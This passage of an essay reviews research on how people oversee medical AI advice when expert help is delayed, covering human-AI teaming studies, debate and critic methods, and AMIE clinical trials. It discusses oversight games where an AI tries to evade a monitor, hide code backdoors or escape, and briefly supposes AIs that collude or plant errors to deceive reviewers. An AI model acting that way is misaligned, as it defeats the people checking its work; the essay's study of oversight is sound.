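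Bowman and colleagues had participants chat with an AI assistant while answering 100 multiple-choice questions. One group answered exam questions, some at professional level. The other group had five minutes to answer each question about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. On the exam questions, people alone scored 57%, the model at its best scored 66%, and people using the model scored 75%. On the story questions, the scores were 49%, 67% and 77%. These results come from only four people per task, because the researchers excluded one person from each group who had done better unaided than the model. When the participants' combined vote on an exam question reached maximum confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

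These people may just have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't, which is a simpler explanation than that they learned to supervise it. Doing this beats both the person alone and the model alone as long as the person knows some things that the model doesn't. On exam questions, people's advantage in knowledge shrinks as models learn more. In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the exam transcripts and found that participants were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one message with the model. This fits the simpler explanation, but harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, which would produce the same pattern.

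Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment without that advantage. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and had them discuss the questions with a model that had answered exactly three of the four correctly. The participants knew the model was usually right and spent about seven minutes on each question. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after, but anyone who had accepted all the model's answers would have scored 75%.

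These results allow a rough estimate of both rates. Each person had one question on which the model was wrong, and 72 of the 192 people still answered it correctly, a catch rate of 37.5%. Their overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. If an AI is wrong one time in ten, about 19% of objections from people like these would be correct, slightly more than the 15% needed for the right to object to break even on the ship.

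That estimate is generous, because participants caught the model through their own questioning in only 40 of the 72 cases. In another 20, the model itself argued for the right answer during the conversation. In the remaining 12, the participant clicked the wrong button, already knew the answer, looked it up or learned nothing useful. If we count only the 40, the catch rate is 21%, and about 11% of objections would be correct.

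Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They caught more of its errors than the others, but their overall accuracy was not reliably better. Offering a £6 bonus for good questioning had no detectable effect.

More time didn't solve the problem in a second study by Recchia and colleagues. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, allowing about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and half also got the model's suggestions about what to look up. Participants scored 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them. Research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, perhaps because they took support for any one of its claims as support for the conclusion. Ten other people who researched the same questions without seeing an AI's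 answer averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than everyone in the main study.

It may therefore help to have the medic write down what they find and suspect before the AI shows its diagnosis. Bowman and colleagues cite work by Bansal and others in which teams did worse when the AI gave its answer before the person had tried the problem. The surgeon ashore has a similar problem if the AI's diagnosis is at the top of the message.

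The poor results extend beyond these questions. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to reduce accuracy when the AI was the better of the two and to increase it when the person was.

### Laypeople with medical chatbots

Recchia and colleagues' first group could send the model the whole question by pressing a button, whereas a medic has to describe the patient to it, and much can go wrong in that description.

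Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults written descriptions of medical situations, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they suspected. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a health website.

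Working alone from the full written account, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as these people did, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

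The transcripts show why participants did not benefit more from the models' knowledge. The models' replies included a relevant condition only about 66% to 73% of the time, partly because participants left out information. In 16 of 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message lacked details needed for a correct answer. Participants then did little to separate the correct suggestions from the wrong ones. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those on the participants' final lists. Two participants described almost the same symptoms of a brain bleed. One received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room, and the second participant, who saw only that answer, had no obvious reason to doubt it.

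These models date from 2024, and current ones would do better on their own. They may also be better at asking for missing symptoms, as a doctor would, which would fix part of the problem. It is less clear that they would help people choose among several suggestions. The participants were also not ill or frightened, and Bean and colleagues suggest more realistic tests once chatbots succeed in tests like this one.

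A ship's medic has more medical training than most of these people. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. On one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with the model did so and none of those without it did. Some medical training may therefore be enough to get useful knowledge out of an AI. But the trial is little evidence that students can catch a model's mistakes, because a student who copied a correct answer would have scored as well as one who had assessed it. Full medical training doesn't guarantee that ability either. Bean and colleagues cite one study of radiologists and another of physicians in which doctors with AI assistance did worse than the AI alone.

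### Two advisers instead of one

A judge who can't assess an argument may still recognize which of two opponents has the stronger case. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and others proposed debate between AI systems, assuming that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with people, many of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a science-fiction story that the judge couldn't see, and they argued for different answers to a question about it, using short quotations. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, an arrangement called consultancy. The adviser argued for an answer chosen at random and so was wrong half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with AI debaters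 and advisers, and with both people and models as judges.

| Experiment | Judge alone | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | not reported | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 as adviser | not reported | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, people as judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, models as judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Michael and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at deception or argument for debate to make a difference. Khan and colleagues' results fit that idea. Khan's team made its advisers more persuasive, mainly by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model predicted the judge would like best. As the advisers became more persuasive, judges became more accurate when two advisers debated and less accurate when they heard from only one. A medic who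 hears only from an AI trained to win approval may likewise become a worse judge as the AI improves.

Half of these single advisers were deliberately arguing for a wrong answer, which made them unusually bad. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker models as judges and found that debate led to more accurate judgments than this kind of adviser on every task. When the adviser could argue for the answer it preferred, which is closer to how a medical AI would work, debate had no consistent advantage overall. Debate made the judges more accurate when the adviser's preferred answer was wrong and less accurate when it was right. A second AI could therefore raise both the medic's catch rate and false-alarm rate.

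Debate may be more useful when the judge starts with a strong opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment in which people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after advice from a single adviser. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, a single adviser raised confidence by 20.0%, while debate raised it by 9.9%. A medic on a ship with no surgeon within reach is less likely to ask for help when confident, so extra confidence in a wrong answer could be worse than the original error.

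*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) raises the worry that a judge may be unable to tell the truth from a sophisticated lie when both are too hard to follow. It proposes that the AIs settle their disagreement together, using methods from mediation, so that less depends on the judge catching a mistake. This might appeal to a medic with little time. But two AIs that had made the same mistake would have no disagreement to settle, and two that were colluding could settle it however they liked.

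### As the gap in ability grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight falls as the AI becomes more capable than its overseer. They had models play either "Guard", the overseer, or "Houdini", which tries to evade oversight, and scored both with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If a Guard has rating G and a Houdini has rating H in a particular game, the Guard's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). A Guard rated 400 points lower should win about one game in eleven.

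General ability translates into skill at different rates in different games, and for the Guard and the Houdini separately. Engels and colleagues assumed that skill stays flat until a model is able enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again when there is nothing left to learn. From the fitted lines they calculated how often oversight would succeed when the two models' general ratings differ by 400 points:

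| Game | What the Guard must do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing both | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

These rates account for the use of a chain of overseers, in which each trusted model checks a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. A longer chain makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed, so two steps that each succeed 90% of the time both succeed only 81% of the time. All four rates fall further as the gap widens. Even the rate for debate is not very reassuring, since a judge choosing between two sides at random would be right half the time.

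The differences between the games are more useful than the percentages. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters gained almost nothing. In Backdoor Code, capability helped the attackers much more than the Guards, because more capable models produced working flaws more often rather than hiding them better. The task an overseer gets may therefore matter as much as the overseer's ability, and a ship should look for tasks on which the medic starts with an advantage. Recchia and colleagues caution that the debate questions stayed equally hard throughout, so more capable judges might simply have known more of the answers.

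All the players were language models, which can be misleading stand-ins for people. In Khan and colleagues' debates, people were clearly better judges than models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a similar difference in experiments on ten scientific and technological discoveries. But models can also do better than the people they stand in for. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a model playing the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did. The model also succeeded and failed on different scenarios than the people did. A developer who tested a shipboard AI only with simulated medics could easily miss the cases in which real medics go wrong.

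### Checking single facts

Bowman and colleagues' participants had five minutes for a story of about 5,000 words, so many used the model as a search tool. They asked it to quote the passage that held the answer and then looked for that passage themselves, or they searched the story for an unusual term in its reply, such as "radium gun". In Khan and colleagues' debates, software marked each quotation that matched the story, which gave the judges firm evidence about a text they had never read. Of the three jobs, checking the AI's claims against a source is the one the experiments most support giving to a layperson who has only minutes. On the ship, the medic could compare the name on the blood sample, the drug on the label and the time of the last temperature reading with what the AI reported.

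A judge who sees only true facts can still reach a false conclusion. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, 52% of judges' errors with a single human adviser arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A medic who confirms every number in the report could miss a number that the AI left out. An independent critic can help by telling the medic where to look.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics on programming problems and grid puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, the same model then acted as a critic and agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Unlike the judges of the hidden stories, this judge could see the whole problem. For three of five pairs of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to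 recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. Those judges accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected right answers about as often as they did without the critic. The medic needs this kind of critic, because it raises the catch rate without many more false alarms.

The other two pairs gained nothing. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked its claims. In one of the pairs that failed, the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, as the judge started to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, particularly as the same two pairs failed both conditions.

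The critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement. On the programming problems, a second adviser arguing for its own answer did not provide the same benefit as a critic. A ship could therefore have a second program write one short objection that names something the medic can check, such as a temperature taken just after a dose of paracetamol. An objection that the blood results fit pancreatitis better would only give the medic another opinion they can't check.

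Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, go further and count only passed checks in favour of a claim, not explanations, however good they sound. They cite a fact-checking study by Si and others in which a model's explanations made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. Under their rule, the person chooses the checks, the AI supplies the details, and each check must have a known limit on how often it would pass a false claim. The rule rejects a claim after one failed check and accepts it after enough passed ones, keeping the chance of ever accepting a false claim below a chosen level, whatever the AI does.

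Suppose the AI claims that all 20 entries in a medication plan match the ship's standing orders, and one of them doesn't. Checking one random entry misses the error 19 times in 20. If the medic picks at random from all 20 entries each time, it takes 59 checks to bring the chance of missing the error below 5%, so checking every entry once would be much quicker. Random checks save time when each one tests the whole claim. For example, a standard test of whether two large tables of numbers were multiplied correctly catches a wrong result at least half the time, so a wrong result has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five such tests.

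The rule also allows for mistakes by the person checking. If the medic carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, a true claim passes all five checks about 90% of the time, but passes all 59 checks only about 30% of the time. Smaller checks are easier to get right, but each extra one is another chance to reject a true claim. Zhang and colleagues also reject any claim that has not passed enough checks when time runs out, which on the ship would mean holding off on the treatment.

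Nobody can give such a limit for a diagnosis, because the chance that a wrong diagnosis would still fit a symptom depends on the patient and the illness. The method therefore seems to suit doses, identities and routes better than medical judgment. Zhang and colleagues have tested it only with models in both roles, and the accepted answers were more accurate for some tasks and models but not for others. Breaking an argument into small steps may not help either. In earlier work by Saunders and others, which Zhang and colleagues cite, each person judged one step of an argument, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

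### Noticing that something is off

Of the 40 people who caught Recchia and colleagues' model by questioning it, most either got it to contradict itself or asked the same question in several ways and compared the replies. Bowman and colleagues' participants restarted the conversation and asked about each possible answer separately, so that the model couldn't fit a new reply to its earlier ones. One of Bean and colleagues' participants held back some information and used it to test the model's suggestions. These methods require no medical knowledge and can be used within a few minutes.

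Recchia and colleagues warn, however, that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competent deceiver or a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent. As models become more coherent, the medic's finding no contradictions will be weaker evidence that all is well, but finding one would still be a good reason to contact the surgeon.

A weak overseer with only a vague doubt can raise it without vetoing the answer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a weak model comment on a strong model's answer without solving the problem or judging whether the answer was right. The strong model then revised its work. On a test of following detailed instructions, its score on a single attempt rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. The gains were smaller on competition mathematics, from 71.7% to 75.0%, and on graduate-level science questions, from 50.5% to 52.0%.

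Some of this improvement may come from having a second try, since Jin and colleagues did not test a strong model revising without comments. When the models had 16 attempts and needed only one success, the score on instructions was 77.8% without comments and 90.8% with them. Even comments selected because they had previously misled the model raised the score to 88.0%. On the science questions, however, such comments eliminated the gain.

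On the ship, the medic might type, "He says the pain started after he fell." Such a comment could improve the diagnosis, and a mistaken comment would usually do less harm than a mistaken veto. But the AI decides what to do with comments, so they don't protect against an AI with aims of its own.

Ruling out a wrong answer is often easier than identifying the right one. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use this to estimate an AI's accuracy on questions that no single expert can answer. For each question, they pick one possible answer at random and ask a specialist in that answer's field whether it is correct. For instance, a cardiologist may be able to say that an illness is not heart-related without knowing what it is.

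When a question has four possible answers and only one is right, the ruled-out answer is equally likely to be any of the three wrong ones. When the AI is wrong, it will therefore have picked the ruled-out answer a third of the time. So if its answers clash with the specialists' rulings in 5% of cases, it is wrong in about 15%. In general, if there are K possible answers and the AI avoids the ruled-out one in a share q of cases, its estimated accuracy is (K − 1)q − (K − 2). This method needs a larger sample than one based on full answers. For an AI that is right 85% of the time on four-choice questions, it takes about 3.4 rulings to match the precision of one full answer.

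Specialists ashore could use this method to estimate the AI's error rate from many ships' pooled records if the questions are assigned at random and the specialists are reliable. The medic can also sometimes rule out a diagnosis. If the sailor has had his appendix removed, the medic needs no training to reject appendicitis.

In most of these experiments, the AI knew at least as much about the case as the judge, who sat at a computer with no patient to look at. A medic can see physical details such as a scar, so the experiments' accuracy figures may understate what a medic can contribute on plain matters of fact. The figures may also overstate a medic's judgment under pressure, since few participants worked against a strict time limit and a wrong answer cost them a bonus at most. Bean and colleagues did give participants information that the AI lacked, but many participants did not pass it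 on. Asking the medic a fixed list of questions about the patient would probably get more of the medic's knowledge to the AI and the surgeon than leaving the medic to decide what to mention.

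## Trials in which doctors review an AI's work later

In the loss model, the surgeon caught 80% of the AI's errors and never spoiled a correct proposal, which are generous assumptions. Trials in which doctors review an AI's medical work after the patient has left give some idea of how close real experts come to that. The trial most like the ship example is reported in Google DeepMind's *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). It tested a version of AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversations, that has to leave every diagnosis and treatment decision to a doctor who reads the case later.

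### How guardrailed AMIE divides the work

AMIE interviews the patient by text chat. It may ask questions freely but may not give individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or recommendation fitted to that patient. It first takes a general history, then lists possible diagnoses and asks questions to help tell them apart, and finally gives the patient a summary to correct. Afterwards it writes a note for the doctor and a draft message to the patient. In this form of hold for review, the doctor edits both, then either authorises the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

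Patients often press for answers, and a model trained to be helpful may give them. A second program, the guardrail agent, checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain advice. It makes at most three attempts per turn so that the patient isn't kept waiting. Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns of earlier conversations to help develop and test the agent. It matched their labels about 96% of the time, although the students agreed with one another on only 80% of turns. The agent runs on the same model as the interviewer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the two may well overlook the same things.

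The note follows a standard medical format called SOAP. "Subjective" covers what the patient reports, "objective" covers measurements and test results, "assessment" gives the possible diagnoses with reasons, and "plan" lists the next steps. The review screen shows the note and the draft message next to the full transcript of the conversation. Ten doctors helped design this screen, and all wanted to see the transcript.

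Vedadi and colleagues wrote 60 scenarios for trained actors playing patients. The actors played each scenario three times, once with AMIE, once with a primary care doctor who had at most about five years' experience, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians worked by text chat under the same ban on advice as AMIE and wrote the same kind of note. Twenty doctors with a median of 12 years in practice then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview. A separate panel of doctors rated the results against an answer key.

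| Who interviewed the patient | Withheld advice | Top diagnosis correct | Reviewer accepted the message, edited or not | Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE | 90.0% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 91.7% | 63.3% | 93.3% | 16.7% |
| Early-career doctors | 71.7% | 53.3% | 80.0% | 20.0% |

AMIE's lapses were borderline, and the raters never judged that it had definitely given advice. Reviewing one of its cases took a doctor about 40% less time than a full consultation by text chat, though the consultation times came from an earlier study. Reviewing AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the other clinicians' cases, probably because AMIE wrote longer notes.

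The actors playing the patients did not get sicker while they waited, so the trial tested review at a distance more than it tested delay. In one scenario, a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain mentioned near the end of her interview that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, a sign of bleeding. AMIE acknowledged that this could be significant and told her that a doctor would email instructions. The reviewing doctor added a warning to go to hospital if the vomiting came back, but the warning would help a real patient only if it arrived before the next bleed. An AI working under a twelve-hour response time would need a standing order that lets it tell patients with certain danger signs to seek help immediately.

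### What the doctors' edits did

The reviewers' edits improved AMIE's diagnosis in four of 60 scenarios, made it worse in 13 and made no difference in 43. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as 13 to four would come up about one time in twenty. The raters judged the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only half of AMIE's cases, and in 43.3% they thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately.

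The 93.3% is high largely because there was little to fix. AMIE's top diagnosis was wrong in about 11 scenarios, compared with 22 for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 28 for the early-career doctors. If reviewers improved only cases where the top diagnosis was wrong, they improved 36%, 45% and 43% of those cases, respectively. These are rough estimates, because an AI program scored the top diagnoses while human raters judged the effect of the edits. But they suggest that reviewers were about as good at fixing AMIE's errors as the other groups' errors, and that they fixed fewer than half in every group, so the loss model's 80% looks optimistic.

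The 13 worse cases are more troubling because the loss model left them out. Suppose the surgeon turns a share s of the AI's right proposals into wrong ones. Review then adds a loss of (1 − p)sL and saves prL. If the AI is wrong one time in ten and the surgeon catches 80% of its errors, the two are equal when s is 8.9%. Above that, holding every case for review would do more harm than good even if the surgeon answered instantly. If the AI's error rate falls to 5%, the limit falls to 4.2%, so a better AI needs a reviewer who is more careful about overruling it.

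The trial doesn't show that s is as high as 21.7%, since a lower rating for a list of diagnoses doesn't mean the patient would have received the wrong treatment. For example, reviewers often cut AMIE's long explanations of its diagnoses, which could lower the rating without affecting care. Vedadi and colleagues also point out that the drop may partly be regression towards the mean. AMIE's diagnoses started with high ratings, so random error made a second rating more likely to be lower than higher.

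Some edits probably helped. Reviewers consistently corrected details that AMIE had made up, and their edits improved its recommendations for follow-up but tended to make its choice of tests worse. Reviewers also often added instructions to seek more urgent care, which AMIE and the human clinicians tended to omit when they were needed. One such instruction could matter more than several small changes to a list of diagnoses, but an average rating gives it no extra weight.

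### Was the strong reviewer strong?

The reviewers were qualified, experienced and used to supervising others. Nobody asked them to diagnose the same patients from scratch, so it is unknown whether they were better at this than AMIE. They may have lacked the knowledge to improve on AMIE's diagnoses, or had it and been unable to use it.

Their working conditions make the second explanation plausible. They could not question the patient or order a test before deciding, and their only alternative to sending the message was to request a follow-up. In interviews afterwards, they asked for options such as phoning the patient or calling an ambulance. They also had no training in this kind of review, found the editing mentally demanding, and sometimes edited for readers the raters didn't have in mind, such as billing staff. The raters were also primary care doctors with a median of 12 years' experience,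 so some of the disapproval may be ordinary disagreement between colleagues.

Vedadi and colleagues warn against reading the results as a contest between AI and clinicians. Doctors learn to link their questions to a diagnosis as they go, but in this study they had to keep the diagnosis to themselves and type everything. The scenarios were invented, and the procedure was designed around an AI's strengths. These cautions apply more to AMIE's lead over the clinicians than to the finding about edits, which comes from comparing AMIE's notes before and after review.

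A later study in a real clinic suggests that a doctor's advantage depends partly on access to the patient. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE interviewed patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. The doctors could then examine and question the patients, and they had the medical records and usually AMIE's transcript. Raters who didn't know whether they were judging AMIE or a doctor found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the treatment plans, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. A surgeon reading a message from a ship is trained as these doctors are but lacks most of their access to the patient and the records.

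### A doctor watching live

The Boston study also used much stricter oversight. A physician watched each conversation live, through a video call with screen sharing, and could stop it. This was necessary partly because AMIE was now allowed to tell patients what their illness might be, for them to discuss with their doctor. The physician was supposed to step in if someone seemed at risk of harm, if the AI distressed the patient, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. The physicians did not stop any of the 100 completed conversations.

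When an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. There were no stops in 100 conversations, so the rate of stops is probably below 3%. At that rate, there could still have been about 43 stops in the clinic's 1,452 urgent-care visits during the study period. Brodeur and colleagues switched to a smaller, faster model after 50 conversations because the first responded too slowly, so the limit for either model alone is nearly 6%.

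That limit applies to how often physicians would stop a conversation, and they might not recognise every dangerous one. If they would recognise only half, the limit on dangerous conversations doubles to about 6%. The study could not measure the share they would recognise, because nobody planted errors for them to find. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, so the result is little evidence of how AMIE would handle one, such as a sailor with a bursting appendix. The study also excluded pregnant patients and people with mental-health complaints. Patients knew that a doctor was watching, which may have made them less likely to push the AI into mistakes.

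The results also don't show that the watching physicians were unnecessary. They never stopped a conversation, but they spoke up in three of the 100 cases, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE when it treated a past operation as upcoming. They also talked to every patient afterwards and had instructions to correct any errors.

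Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, describe live supervision as one way to maximise safety and review after the conversation as another possible workflow. They note that the Boston study had no controlled comparison. Neither study compared the two kinds of oversight on the same cases, so nobody knows how much safety is lost when the expert reviews the conversation later. Live supervision also occupies a doctor for the whole conversation, and it is impossible for a ship with a twelve-hour response time.

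### Which errors experts catch

A more direct way to measure how well experts review an AI is to give them advice that is known to be wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that did this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, but for some physicians its advice contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group consulted it, and the physicians exposed to flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Since everyone had been trained, the trial can't show whether the course helped, but the course didn't fully protect them from flawed advice.

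The way an AI presents its advice seems to strongly affect whether doctors accept it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with and without a language model, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when they did not think any of the model's cited sources supported its answer, but only 35% of the time when they thought at least one did. They also adopted correct advice more often when they saw such support, 77% of the time compared with 34%. The citations may not have caused the whole difference, because physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been readier to see support for it. A reviewer who resists only 35% of wrong advice is hardly better than the medic in the loss model.

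Other trials also fail to show that adding a doctor to a capable AI improves accuracy. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Everett and others in which doctors used an AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, but neither clearly did better than the AI alone. It also cites a study by Jabbour and others in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not correct this. In most of these experiments the doctor saw the advice straight away, so they provide evidence about experts' judgment but not about the effects of delay.

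Doctors reviewing written drafts seem to be better at removing false content than at adding missing content. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. The audit also found six omissions, but physicians writing by hand left out the same items more than half the time, so most were probably unimportant. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) found 0.27 errors per draft in the replies to patients that clinicians used and 0.69 in those they didn't use. Subtle reasoning errors, such as failing to send a patient for more urgent care, made up a larger share of the errors in the drafts they used. Clinicians apparently rejected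 drafts with obvious errors and accepted some with less obvious errors.

The way a doctor edits an AI's draft can also introduce errors. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, asked nine eye doctors to answer 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing an AI's draft directly, or telling the AI what to change. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing but produced mistakes. A surgeon who replies "change the antibiotic and shorten the course" should therefore see the revised order before the medic acts on it, which could mean another twelve-hour wait. Writing out the complete order would be safer.

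Careful review may not save much time either. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports. The drafts were about as good as the physicians' own work, but reviewing them took as long as usual because the physicians were still responsible for every statement. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that AI-drafted replies did not consistently save time. AMIE's 40% time saving may come mostly from sparing the doctor the interview. If a ship's AI sends more cases because they are easy to write up, the surgeon's queue and response time could grow.

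None of the AIs in these trials was trying to get a bad proposal past the reviewer. Planted errors come closest to simulating this, but people chose them in advance. An AI with its own aims could pick the errors itself and support each one with a citation.

### Relying on a record the AI wrote

Doctors who check an AI's notes in an ordinary clinic have usually just seen the patient, so they can compare the notes with what they remember, which a surgeon ashore can't do. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions are especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of the British family doctors who used such tools said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation.

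Even doctors who were present may not check closely. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* found that physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left about 15% of notes unedited. The average for individual physicians ranged from 2% to 69%. A good note may need few changes, so these figures don't measure carelessness, but the wide range suggests that the amount of checking depends heavily on the physician.

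In the AMIE trial, about 12.5% of the AI's notes contained something made up or misremembered, about the same share as in notes by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. In one error that would be serious on the ship, AMIE's note left out a patient's pain in the upper right of the belly, then cited the absence of such pain as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder. A surgeon who had only the note would find that argument sensible.

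A doctor would find that error in the transcript only by reading it closely. The woman with the coffee-ground vomit had told AMIE that she sometimes took ibuprofen, which can cause ulcers. AMIE's plan warned against spicy food, large meals and alcohol but didn't mention ibuprofen, and the reviewing doctor, who had the transcript on screen, didn't add it. In the Boston clinic, doctors reported in 16 of 60 surveys that they hadn't had a chance to look at the transcript or summary before the appointment.

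A transcript also can't contain answers to questions the AI never asked. AMIE covered 64.2% of the danger-sign questions on the trial's checklists, more than either group of clinicians. A good doctor wouldn't need to ask them all, but the reviewer had no way to ask the rest. AMIE also often left the "objective" section empty, even though the actors had readings such as temperature and blood pressure ready to give. When a nurse practitioner or physician assistant interviewed the woman with stomach pain, they asked for these readings and also learned that her stools had been black and tarry, another sign of bleeding.

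The AI's reasoning is probably a poor substitute for the missing facts. Brodeur and colleagues analysed AMIE's internal reasoning and found that its confidence rose during conversations whether or not it was right. They concluded that showing doctors this reasoning was unlikely to improve their diagnoses, and it was also too long to read before an appointment.

Different kinds of record would let the surgeon check different things:

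| What the surgeon receives | What it lets the surgeon check | What it can still hide |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's note | Whether the conclusion follows from the stated facts | Facts that the AI left out or invented |
| The full transcript | Whether the note matches what the sailor said | Questions the AI never asked, and how the sailor looked |
| Raw images and readings | Whether the AI interpreted them correctly | A badly placed probe or a faulty sensor |
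| The medic's own measurements and observations, sent separately | Whether the AI started from the right facts | Anything the medic didn't think to check |

Video would fill some of the gaps in a transcript. *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026) compared a video version of AMIE with a text version and with doctors on video, using 100 scenarios and 300 consultations with actors. Raters found the video version better than both at drawing out physical signs and guiding patients through an examination. The ship could record such an examination and send it to the surgeon, who might then notice the sailor's grey face. However, the AI would still decide where to point the camera unless the medic did.

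An AI's early guesses can also contaminate later records. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) added AI-written text to hospital records and had language models summarise the records. Tentative diagnoses passed into the summaries with no support in the record, and standard quality measures didn't detect them. A clinician who checked 24 pairs of summaries found ten cases of this, all worded as possibilities. On the ship, "possible appendicitis" in the AI's first note could turn up in every later summary until it looked as if several people had suspected it. The log should therefore show who first suggested each diagnosis and on what evidence.

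Under the loss model, independent measurements appear to be well worth the medic's time. If better evidence raised the surgeon's catch rate for shared errors from 40% to 80%, it would prevent 4 units of harm per case, as much as four hours of waiting causes. A medic might spend twenty minutes taking the sailor's temperature and pulse with separate instruments, pressing on the belly and writing down what hurts. If this gave the surgeon even a quarter of that improvement, it would prevent much more harm than the delay causes.

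## Simulations of space missions with delayed expert help

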